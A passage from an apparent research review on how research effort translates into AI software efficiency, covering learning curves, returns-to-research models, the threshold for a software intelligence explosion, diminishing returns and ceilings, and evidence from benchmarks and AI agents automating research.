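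Real technologies improve more slowly than that, and McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a reason. In their model a technology has many components, and changing one means changing others that depend on it. If each change affects d components, all d get new random costs, and the designer keeps the change only if their total falls. With d = 3, halving the cost cuts the chance of another success to an eighth, because all three new costs have to be low together. Eight times as many trials per halving means an exponent of 1/3, and a progress ratio of about 0.8. The general result is

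w = 1/(γd)

where γ is higher when low-cost variants of a component are rarer. It equals 1 in the even draw above. The model also gives a reason for irregular progress. If one component is much more entangled than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the cost, and the technology stagnates until someone improves it.

Economists have applied the same idea to research. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a search through a given set of possibilities, and basic research as work that shifts the set. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* uses a search model to explain why research staff grew rapidly in the United States while productivity growth did not rise. In AI, inventing the transformer opened a new set of possibilities, and tuning a transformer is a search within that set. A learning curve fitted during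 a period of tuning would not predict the next such invention.

A power law is weak evidence for search. Novikov derives a power law too, from a learner who meets some situations often and others rarely. The learner masters the common situations early, and progress slows as only rare ones remain. If all situations are equally common, the curve is exponential. Novikov concludes that one cannot infer how a system learns from the shape of its learning curve.

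### From aircraft to algorithms

A developer learns nothing about training by copying a finished model, so the number of copies is a poor substitute for cumulative output. The number of models trained is a better one, but it gives a small test run the same weight as a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. In the search model, each experiment is a trial, which is a reason to count experiments. Researcher-years are easier to count, but they don't account for differences in compute, which let some researchers run more experiments than others.

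The exponent depends on how effort is measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses annual growth rates of 110 per cent for software researchers and about 140 per cent for headcount at AI laboratories. If efficiency triples every year and cumulative effort grows as fast as current effort, as it does once growth has been steady for long enough, Sahal's identity gives the exponents below. The last row assumes that experiment compute quadruples each year, as the training compute of notable models has.

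| Measure of effort | Yearly growth | Exponent b | Fall in compute needed per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software researchers | 2.1-fold | 1.48 | 64% |
| Laboratory headcount | 2.4-fold | 1.25 | 58% |
| Experiment compute | 4-fold | 0.79 | 42% |

All three are far above the 20 per cent typical of manufacturing. Algorithms may simply be easier to improve than aircraft. But the exponents could also be inflated, as milk's was, if much of the gain came from something other than the effort being counted. An exponent of 1.48 is hard to get from the search model because it requires γd to be about 0.7. Since d can't be less than 1, very good variants would have to be unusually common. Counting experiment compute removes this difficulty, which is some reason to think headcount understates the number of trials.

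METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has produced the closest thing to a direct experience curve for AI software (METR, 2026). It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. From two interviews with prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes around 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. A language model's estimates of the effort behind each contribution gave a roughly similar figure.

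METR also found that the average proportional gain per record and the effort behind it had changed little since January 2025. Under a learning curve, a 1 per cent gain in A requires a rise of 1/b per cent in S, so the hours needed for each 1 per cent gain should double whenever S doubles. If b were 1 and a 1 per cent gain took 16 hours, cumulative effort would be 1,600 hours, less than a year's work for one person, and the contest's contributors would soon have doubled it. At face value, efficiency has therefore risen faster than a learning curve allows. METR found the stability surprising and calls the language model's estimates very speculative. Contributors also draw on ideas from the rest of machine learning, and nobody has counted the hours spent on those ideas.

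METR then gave AI agents the same task, starting from the record of March 2026. The best agents matched what the same money would buy in human labour up to a budget of about $3,000, but human labour was better value beyond that. METR suggests this is because agents can find only some kinds of improvement and run out of them sooner. If so, agents and people have separate learning curves, and combining their hours into a single S would be misleading.

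### Records in machine learning and other algorithms

Benchmark records go back much further than the speedrun. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured error rates in log-odds, a scale on which a fall from 10 to 5 per cent counts about as much as a fall from 2 to 1. On this scale, the nth improvement on a benchmark was roughly proportional to n^(−0.57), so the tenth was about a quarter the size of the first.

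Erdil and Sevilla tested the pattern by forecasting the latest improvement on each of 254 benchmarks from the earlier ones. The power law had an average error of 16.9 per cent, against 24 per cent for a forecast of no improvement. A formula in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3 per cent, and they couldn't determine which formula was right. They also estimated that about one in fifty improvements should be ten times larger than recent ones.

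Returns per record diminish, but this isn't yet a Wright's law learning curve, because the horizontal axis is the number of records and the effort behind each record is unknown. Many records also came from larger models, so the gains reflect added compute as well as efficiency.

If researchers search at random and make trials at a constant rate, the wait for each new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla found waits that were constant or grew slowly, both in machine learning and in 1,731 video-game speedrun records. Random search can still be right if the number of trials per year grows exponentially, as it may well have in AI. But Erdil and Sevilla object that a search model can fit any series of records if its rate of trials and set of possibilities can be chosen freely, so it no longer explains much.

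Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, related progress to current inputs instead of accumulated ones. They measure output with an index of improvements across 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets. The index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They model research output as proportional to K^0.2·L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' output that goes on pay, not from a fit to the trend. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years adds only one doubling of output per decade. Papers and patents grew at about that rate, but the benchmark index grew considerably faster. One explanation they give is that AI's share of all computing has risen, a change their measure of K leaves out.

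Other kinds of algorithm have improved at very different rates. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered evidence on logic solvers, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning:

| Task | Progress |
|---|---|
| Logic solvers, in competitions | 5–15% a year |
| Chess programs | about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, roughly half from hardware |
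| Go programs | about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, roughly half from hardware |
| Factoring | record number grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades, hardware included |
| Mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation | speed roughly doubled each year on the same hardware |

Across the tasks, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as hardware did. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years. The faster rates may be unrepresentative, because people tend to write retrospectives about problems on which progress has been good. Grace found faster progress on logic problems chosen in retrospect than on those in planned competitions.

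Grace could not turn these histories into learning curves because effort is harder to measure than results. Even when one person writes a chess program, it's unclear how many hours they spend on it and how many of the ideas come from other programmers. Moore's law predicts smooth progress per year, but so does Wright's law if effort grew smoothly.

### Practice or deliberate research?

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show what causes costs to fall. The traditional explanation is learning by doing, in which workers get better at making something with practice. But a company that expects to sell more also has more reason to pay for research, and Lafond and colleagues cite an argument that this is why cost and experience move together. Causation can also run in the other direction, since a lower price brings in more buyers and raises output. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation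 between cost and cumulative production as well established, but not the causal link.

The effects of practice and deliberate research are even harder to separate in an AI company. A large training run is both an experiment and a way to make a product, and the same staff often work on both. Better efficiency also makes models more useful, which attracts money for more researchers and chips, so cumulative effort would rise with efficiency even if the extra effort achieved little. A company that cut its research staff but kept training new models would keep improving at nearly the same rate if practice drives the gains. If deliberate research drives them, the company's progress would slow, and a learning curve fitted to the number of models trained would not predict the slowdown.

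## How does research effort turn into efficiency in the returns-to-research model?

In the returns-to-research model, the growth rate of efficiency depends on how much research is under way and how far efficiency has already risen. Jones (1995) proposed the model for economic growth in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Industrial countries had hired many more researchers without growing any faster, which contradicted earlier theories in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of productivity growth. Jones kept research as the source of growth but added a term for its rising difficulty. Models of AI progress use the same equation, with the efficiency of AI software in place of the productivity of an economy.

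### The law of motion

The equation is

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, in log points a year. The symbols on the right are:

- E, the research effort at that moment. Its exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling effort less than doubles the growth rate. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.
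- A, the efficiency reached so far. Its exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 2/3 and efficiency has risen eightfold, the same effort produces a quarter of the growth rate it once did, because 8 to the power 2/3 is 4.
- θ, a constant that depends on the units of effort and time. It affects how fast everything happens, but not whether growth speeds up or slows down.

Many papers write the law as dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. This version gives the absolute gain in efficiency instead of the percentage gain. In the example with β at 2/3, φ is 1/3. After the eightfold rise in A, the same effort adds twice as much to A as before, but the percentage gain is a quarter of what it was because A is eight times larger. Past discoveries raise the absolute gain from a given effort when φ is positive and reduce it when φ is negative.

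Setting β to zero and λ to 1 gives the older theory, in which growth is proportional to research effort. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, tests this theory against the history of computer chips. Transistor density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year for decades while research effort rose 18-fold. Under the older theory, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Jones estimates that β is about 0.2 for chips, assuming no duplication.

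### Adding up the effort

The law gives a growth rate at each moment. To find the level of efficiency, we have to integrate it, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) do in *Estimating Idea Production*. Multiplying both sides by A^β puts all the efficiency terms on the left:

A^(β−1)·dA/dt = θ·E^λ

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides from time 0 to time t and multiplying by β gives

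A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ·∫E^λ dt

For a given level of effort, a year of research adds the same amount to A^β however high efficiency, A, already is. But equal proportional gains in A require larger and larger increases in A^β. If β is 2/3, raising A from 1 to 8 raises A^β from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, while raising A from 8 to 64 raises A^β from 4 to 16, a gain of 12. The second eightfold improvement therefore takes four times as much research as the first.

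If λ is 1, the integral is simply the effort spent since time 0. If we also count the earlier effort that produced A(0), the equation becomes A^β = βθS, where S is cumulative effort, so

A = (βθS)^(1/β)

This is a learning curve with exponent b = 1/β, so a β of 2/3 gives an exponent of 1.5. If someone counts effort only from 2012, leaving out the decades of earlier work, the curve will not be a straight line on logarithmic axes until the new effort far exceeds the old.

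When λ is below 1, the timing of effort matters as well as the total. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory that employs 100 researchers for four years adds 4 × √100 = 40 units to the integral, while one that employs 400 researchers for one year adds √400 = 20. Both plans use 400 researcher-years, but the slower one raises A^β by twice as much because the researchers duplicate less of one another's work. A learning curve in cumulative effort would predict the same gain from both plans.

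### Steady growth and what happens outside it

Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_E for the growth rate of effort. Taking the logarithm of the law and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ·g_E − β·g_A

The left-hand side is the proportional rate at which growth itself speeds up or slows down. Rising effort pushes it up and rising difficulty pushes it down. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two cancel and

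g_A/g_E = λ/β = r

This ratio, the returns to research (r), is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort doubles every year and r is 1.5, efficiency rises each year by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, which is 0.69 × 1.5 = 1.04 log points. The chip figures give a rough check on the identity. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 50 years, or 6 per cent a year, while efficiency grew 35 per cent a year, so r is about 35 / 6, or 6. With λ at 1, β is then 0.17, close to Jones's figure.

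Under steady growth, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. For example, a λ of 1 with a β of 2/3 produces the same 2.8-fold yearly gain as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1/3.

A one-off increase in effort permanently raises the level of efficiency but only temporarily raises its growth rate. Suppose λ = 1, β = 2/3 and effort doubles every year, and a company suddenly hires enough people to double its effort on top of that trend. The exponential growth rate of efficiency immediately doubles, which raises the pace from 2.8-fold a year to 8-fold. But further gains now get harder faster than effort grows, so the pace falls to 4-fold a year after one year and 3.3-fold after two. In the long run, it returns to 2.8-fold a year, with efficiency 2.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

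The adjustment period makes it risky to estimate r as the ratio of growth rates, g_A/g_E. If effort goes from doubling every year to quadrupling every year, the ratio in this example drops to 0.75 at first, because effort growth has doubled and efficiency growth has not yet responded. It recovers to 1.2 after one year and 1.4 after two, approaching the true value of 1.5. When effort growth slows, the ratio is too high for a while.

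Erdil and colleagues found an error of this kind in data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Effort grew by 23 per cent a year and efficiency by 55 per cent, so the simple ratio is 2.4. Fitting the full law statistically gave an r of only 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. If those values are right, efficiency was growing faster than effort could sustain, and its growth should have been slowing. The law also implies that adjustment is slow when λ and g_E are both small. With the Stockfish values, half of the adjustment takes about eight years, and the data cover only eleven. However, a visible part of the gain came from a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, and a smooth law cannot explain the timing of that jump.

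### When AI does the research

So far the amount of effort has been a decision for companies and governments. If AI systems do all the research, effort depends on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets this out in its simplest form, E = cA, where c is a fixed stock of computing hardware. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting cA for E in the law of motion gives

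(dA/dt)/A = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down. If they are equal, growth is steady without any increase in hardware or staff. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a toy example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI systems. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The next doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months, and the one after that takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples with each doubling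 while the workforce only doubles.

Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency.

In general, if there is no duplication, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time needed changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1):

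| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Result if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 46-fold gain in a year |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4,096-fold gain in a year |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.79 | infinite after 4.8 months |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.63 | infinite after 2.7 months |

The threshold depends only on r, but the pace of acceleration depends on λ and β separately. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) writes the exponent λ − β as β(r − 1). If r stays at 1.5 while λ falls from 1 to 0.5, β must fall from 2/3 to 1/3, which halves the exponent. Each doubling then takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.79 times, and efficiency becomes infinite after 9.2 months instead of 4.8.

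Authors write the threshold in several ways that are easy to confuse. In φ notation it is φ + λ > 1, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses for the case in which AI labour is the only input. Cunningham and colleagues get a similar sum by adding two feedback loops, one running directly from the level of efficiency to further improvements and the other running through more capable AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. This also has a threshold of 1, but at other values it differs from the returns to research. With λ at 1 and β at 2/3, for example, the returns to research are 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.33.

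Ord compares the model's prediction of infinite efficiency to singularities in physics, which show that a model must stop working before a certain point. The equation might still describe efficiency well over many doublings before then. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever while efficiency stays finite at every date, as it would if dA/dt were proportional to A·log(A). The power law in Jones's equation excludes this case, so a forecast of infinite efficiency by a certain date depends on the choice of equation as well as on the value of r.

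### A large speed-up with r below 1

If r is below 1, progress eventually slows, but it can be very fast before then. Research effort may jump suddenly when AI takes over the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. Under the law of motion, that jump in effort causes a jump in the growth rate, whatever the value of r.

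Forethought guesses that the jump would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. That guess is cautious under the law. If effort rose a thousandfold and progress sped up only three- to sixfold, λ would be between about 0.16 and 0.26, which implies heavy duplication. A shortage of compute for experiments could also explain the small speed-up.

With r = 0.7 and a first doubling time of one month, as in the table, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought compares this to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together. Efficiency would rise 46-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 2.4-fold in the third. Progress in the third year would be slower than before automation, when efficiency doubled every six months and so rose 4-fold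 a year, but the total gain over the three years would be more than 400-fold.

These figures assume no duplication. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 0.7, β is lower, so difficulty rises more slowly and the first-year gain is about 150-fold. For a given r and starting pace, duplication therefore makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual.

Growing hardware also changes the picture, as Epoch AI points out. If the stock of chips grows at rate g_c, research effort grows at g_c + g_A, because there are more chips and each does more research. Putting this into the steady-growth identity gives

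g_A = g_c·r/(1 − r)

With r at 0.7 and the stock of chips doubling every year, efficiency grows 5-fold a year. Without the feedback from efficiency to effort, the same growth in chips would give only a 1.6-fold yearly gain. Progress can therefore stay fast indefinitely with r below 1, but only if companies keep adding chips at the same rate, because software improvements alone could not sustain it.

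### Assumptions behind the threshold

The law combines all research effort into a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects that this lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is a serious problem for the AI case, because E = cA treats cheaper AI labour as though it could do every research task. Research also requires experiments, and if AI labour is a poor substitute for the compute they need, r above 1 is no longer enough for acceleration.

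Another assumption is that a gain in efficiency produces an equal gain in research labour. But A measures training efficiency, and the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli adds an exponent η for the conversion, so that a 1 per cent rise in A increases AI research labour by η per cent. The quantity that has to exceed 1 is then

r_E = λη/β

If r is 1.5 but η is only 0.5, their product is 0.75, and progress slows. The conversion could also be better than one for one. Ord notes that the model covers only cheaper research labour, whereas AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He therefore considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI could always choose the better mix of the two.

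The conversion exponent, η, also corrects for the choice of progress measure. If progress is measured by A² instead of A, a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain, β halves and λ/β doubles, although nothing about research has changed. But η also halves, so λη/β stays the same. We can therefore infer little about self-sustaining acceleration from an r estimated from chess ratings, training compute or the size of a model's errors until we know how that measure translates into research labour.

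The exponents may not stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues warn that acceleration at one time does not imply acceleration later. Near a physical limit on what fixed hardware can do, more research would not help and r would fall to zero. Forethought expects r to decline as software approaches that limit, but sees no reason to think the limit is only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can automate AI research. An r above 1 today would then predict acceleration for some number of doublings, but the law can't be used to calculate how many.

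Finally, the equation has no delay between a rise in efficiency and the use of the improved AI systems for research. Ord shows that efficiency can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, no matter how large the improvements are. In Forethought's accelerating example, the tenth doubling takes less than five days, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. Forethought replies that companies could use some of the efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. That would delay the acceleration without preventing it, as long as companies could keep making each run shorter than the last.

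## In what sense do improvements get harder to find?

Research can yield less per researcher for three reasons. People working at the same time may duplicate one another's work (a duplication exponent λ below 1). The easy improvements may already have been made (a difficulty term β above 0). Or efficiency may be near its maximum possible value.

### Overlap, difficulty and ceilings

Suppose a laboratory quadruples its staff and finds, a few years later, that efficiency is growing only twice as fast as before. If this is entirely because researchers duplicate each other's work, growth doubled as soon as the new people started, and cutting the staff back to its original size would return growth to the old rate. If it is because improvements became harder to find, growth quadrupled at first and then fell as the easy gains ran out, and cutting the staff back would now leave growth at half its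 original rate.

Improvements get harder to find because researchers can discover each idea only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. A ceiling on efficiency is a stricter constraint. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that runs calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient, however much they spend.

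### Research productivity in chips and in the whole economy

The best-known evidence that improvements get harder to find comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output by the effective number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research.

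Research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold while Moore's law continued at a steady rate, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year, a rate that halves it every 13 years.

β measures difficulty per unit of progress, and it is only about 0.2 for chips, whereas Bloom and colleagues put it at about 3 for the whole economy. Chips look like the harder field in the yearly rates above because they progressed far more quickly. Both β figures assume no duplication and would be lower with it.

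Anne Marie Knott argued in *Is R&D Getting Harder, or Are Companies Just Getting Worse At It?* (2017) that the fall in research productivity could come from bad management. If opportunities were running out, even the best companies should get less from their research over time, but Knott found that across the economy they did not. The best companies did get less from their research within narrowly defined industries, but companies responded by creating new industries. Knott and Trey Cummings later linked part of the decline to companies increasingly hiring chief executives from outside, who often know less about the company's technology.

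Bloom and colleagues' case studies partly answer this. Aggregate figures could mislead if research spread over a growing number of products, so they looked at single products and found that research productivity fell there too. Boeing and Hünermund also found diminishing returns in China and Germany, in the one replication listed in FORRT's atlas entry for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Bad management could still be part of the explanation, but it would have to be bad in much the same way in three quite different economies.

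Knott's result for narrow industries agrees with the case studies. The remaining dispute is over whether new fields open up quickly enough to make up for the old ones running out. In machine learning, a β fitted to years of tuning one network design could be too high if a new design is about to appear, and a β fitted to a period that included a new design could be too low.

### Difficulty that depends on past effort

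In the law of motion from the previous section, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress harder by the same factor, whether efficiency has doubled twice or forty times. The law sets no ceiling on efficiency, so efficiency keeps rising for as long as research continues.

Difficulty could instead depend on how much searching people have already done. With no duplication, the equation is then

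(dA/dt)/A = θ·E·S^(−ψ)

where ψ sets how quickly difficulty rises with cumulative effort, S. If ψ is 1, this integrates to A ∝ S^θ, which is the learning curve again. If ψ is below 1, efficiency eventually outruns any power of effort. If ψ is above 1, even infinite effort brings only a finite gain, although the equation contains no explicit limit.

With ψ at 1, the two forms agree as long as all progress comes from the effort being counted. They differ when a laboratory gains efficiency from work done elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory becomes eight times as efficient by reading a rival's paper. If difficulty depends on efficiency, with β at 2/3, its own researchers will then make proportional gains at a quarter of the old rate, whereas if difficulty depends on past effort, their rate won't change. A year of failed research raises S but not A, so it makes later progress harder only if difficulty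 depends on past effort. Laboratories that copied a method at a known date could in principle provide evidence of which form is more accurate, if they kept records of their own progress before and after.

### Draws from a distribution of ideas

Kortum's search model gives a deeper reason to expect one form or another. As in Muth's random search, the state of the art is the best idea drawn so far. The form depends on the upper tail of the distribution of ideas, meaning how rare very good ones are.

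Suppose the chance that an idea has efficiency above x is proportional to x^(−α). The best of N draws is then typically proportional to N^(1/α), so α plays the part of β, and difficulty is a constant power of efficiency. Thinner tails behave quite differently:

| Upper tail of the distribution | Gain from going from 1,000 to 2,000 trials | Gain from going from 1 million to 2 million |
|---|---|---|
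| Power law, α = 2/3 | 183% | 183% |
| Exponential | 9% | 5% |
| Uniform up to a maximum | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

Kortum showed that exponentially growing research produces steady exponential growth in productivity only if the distribution of new ideas' quality has a power-law tail. With an exponential tail, each doubling of the number of ideas tried improves the best one found by the same absolute amount, so the percentage gain shrinks towards zero even though quality has no upper limit.

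Muth's model, which drew costs uniformly between 0 and 1, belongs in the first row. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, and costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, so α is 1 and efficiency has no maximum. If the lowest possible cost were 0.01 instead, efficiency could never exceed 100. The first few dozen trials would look almost the same in both cases. We can use a record of past improvements to learn about the part of the distribution that researchers have already searched, but the returns to future research depend on the part they haven't.

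### A ceiling that stays hidden for years

A ceiling is easy to add to the law of motion. With λ at 1 and a maximum efficiency of M, one version is

(dA/dt)/A = θ·E·(A^(−β) − M^(−β))

When A is far below M, the second term is negligible and the model reduces to the constant-power law. When A reaches M, growth stops. In the table below, β is 2/3, the ceiling M is 100,000 times the starting efficiency, and cumulative effort doubles every year.

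| Year | Efficiency, constant power | Efficiency, with ceiling | Growth factor over the past year, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4,100 | 3,800 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 23,000 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 260,000 | 78,000 | 1.6 |
| 14 | 2.1 million | 100,000 | 1.03 |

After eight years and a gain of nearly 4,000-fold, the two models differ by 8 per cent. Nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency that precisely, given that published estimates of a single year's progress differ several-fold. The constant-power forecast is more than three times too high after 12 years and 21 times too high after 14.

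Software improvement on fixed hardware must have some limit, because a given set of chips can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms. The limit may be very far away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that software could probably raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, leaving aside human constraints. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, include a limit in their simulations and let the returns to research (r) decline as software approaches it. Their range for the limit is very speculative and comes largely from asking people to guess.

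How returns decline matters as much as how far away the limit is. Suppose the limit is 12 orders of magnitude away and r starts at 1.5. In the ceiling equation above, r stays close to 1.5 for most of that distance and drops below 1 only when efficiency passes 19 per cent of the maximum, after a 190-billion-fold gain. If r instead falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain and reaches zero at the limit, it drops below 1 after a 10,000-fold gain. If AI systems were doing all the research on fixed hardware, acceleration would then stop at that point. We could hardly tell from current data which case we are in.

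*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, keeps the constant power for most of the range. In the model, ideas get harder to find as software improves, while AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. Progress levels off near the limits of intelligence, but these limits usually have little effect on the time needed to reach superintelligence. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than difficulty rises. With median parameters and only taste improving, difficulty rises faster, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations.

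Ignoring the rising difficulty of finding improvements can shift a forecast by years. The group's earlier timelines model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which amounts to a β of zero. Correcting this, together with lower estimates of how much AI was helping, delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion forecast from the same time as the earlier model, did allow for diminishing returns. It estimated that a fixed number of human researchers with fixed hardware would typically take 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 years to reach the next milestone and 95 years to reach the one after that. The milestones aren't evenly spaced, so the rise from 4 to 95 years reflects the distances between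 them as well as increasing difficulty. The 80 per cent interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, which suggests how little anyone knows about β that far ahead.

### Improvements within reach of an AI agent

All the forms so far describe the state of the art by a single number, either A or S. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, use two. Improvements are like apples on a tree, and an AI agent can pick only those below a certain height, whereas people can reach all of them. The share of improvements that remains is

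h·e^(−mx − ay) + (1 − h)·e^(−mx)

Here h is the share of improvements that agents can find, x and y are spending on people and agents, and m and a are the rates at which people and agents find improvements per dollar. The first term covers the low improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find.

For example, suppose people find about a tenth of the remaining improvements for each $1 million spent. Agents can reach only 40 per cent of the improvements, but they search 20 times as productively per dollar. The best plan is to spend the first $1.3 million on agents, which find 37 per cent of all the improvements. Finding that many with people alone would cost $4.6 million. After the first $1.3 million, agents have so few improvements left within reach that the next dollar is better spent on people.

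In this model, a new agent produces a one-off jump in efficiency. Once people take over again, they find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, so the agent's gains last but progress slows again. The next generation of agents can find harder improvements, which produces another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

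How hard improvements are to find now depends on who is looking. Two laboratories with the same efficiency can have different prospects if one used agents that found all the easy improvements and the other used people who found a mix of easy and hard ones. Running an agent twice as long also gives less than twice the progress. This fits METR's result on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents matched human labour on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones.

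Other evidence from early 2026 also fits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but described none as ground-breaking. In the speedrun, two contributions from AI systems saved 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, whereas Muon, a training method that people devised, saved 21 per cent. These cases are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, since h should rise with every generation.

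If agents improve AI itself, the improvements they find also enable them to find harder ones. Progress can then continue without people, as long as there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the agents' current ability that finding them raises the next generation's ability by more than the previous gain. Too few improvements at that level of difficulty would stop the process, even if there were plenty of harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model a proof of concept. It also treats AI labour as abundant, which Tadepalli criticises in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so it can't describe a company that runs short of chips for its agents.

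### Growth spurts on easy components

AI may also speed up work on some parts of training far more than on others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in optimising inference, and smaller ones where it takes more, as in designing network architectures. Such uneven progress is likely to produce growth spurts, in which efficiency gains speed up for a while and then stall.

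Suppose a training run has two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI agents keep doubling the efficiency of the first while the second stays the same. Total compute falls from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1, so overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent with the first doubling, then by 20, 11 and 6 per cent. Even if each doubling took the same effort, someone who saw only the totals would conclude that ideas were rapidly getting harder to find. However efficient the first process becomes, overall efficiency cannot more than double until somebody improves the second.

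A component that is easy to improve can also reach its own limit, as with the kernel at 50 per cent efficiency. In both cases, a few quarters of rapid acceleration would be weak evidence that r is above 1 for training as a whole. Gains broken down by component would be much more informative than the total, because they would show whether the components that now use most of the compute are improving too.

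### What could make improvements easier to find

Some discoveries create new easy improvements. One contributor to the speedrun borrowed a pattern of connections from a 2015 image-processing network, which saved 8 per cent of the training time, and later records built on it. Cunningham and Shetty leave this effect out of their equations but acknowledge that each human discovery makes room for agents to find further improvements. The effect lowers β in the law of motion.

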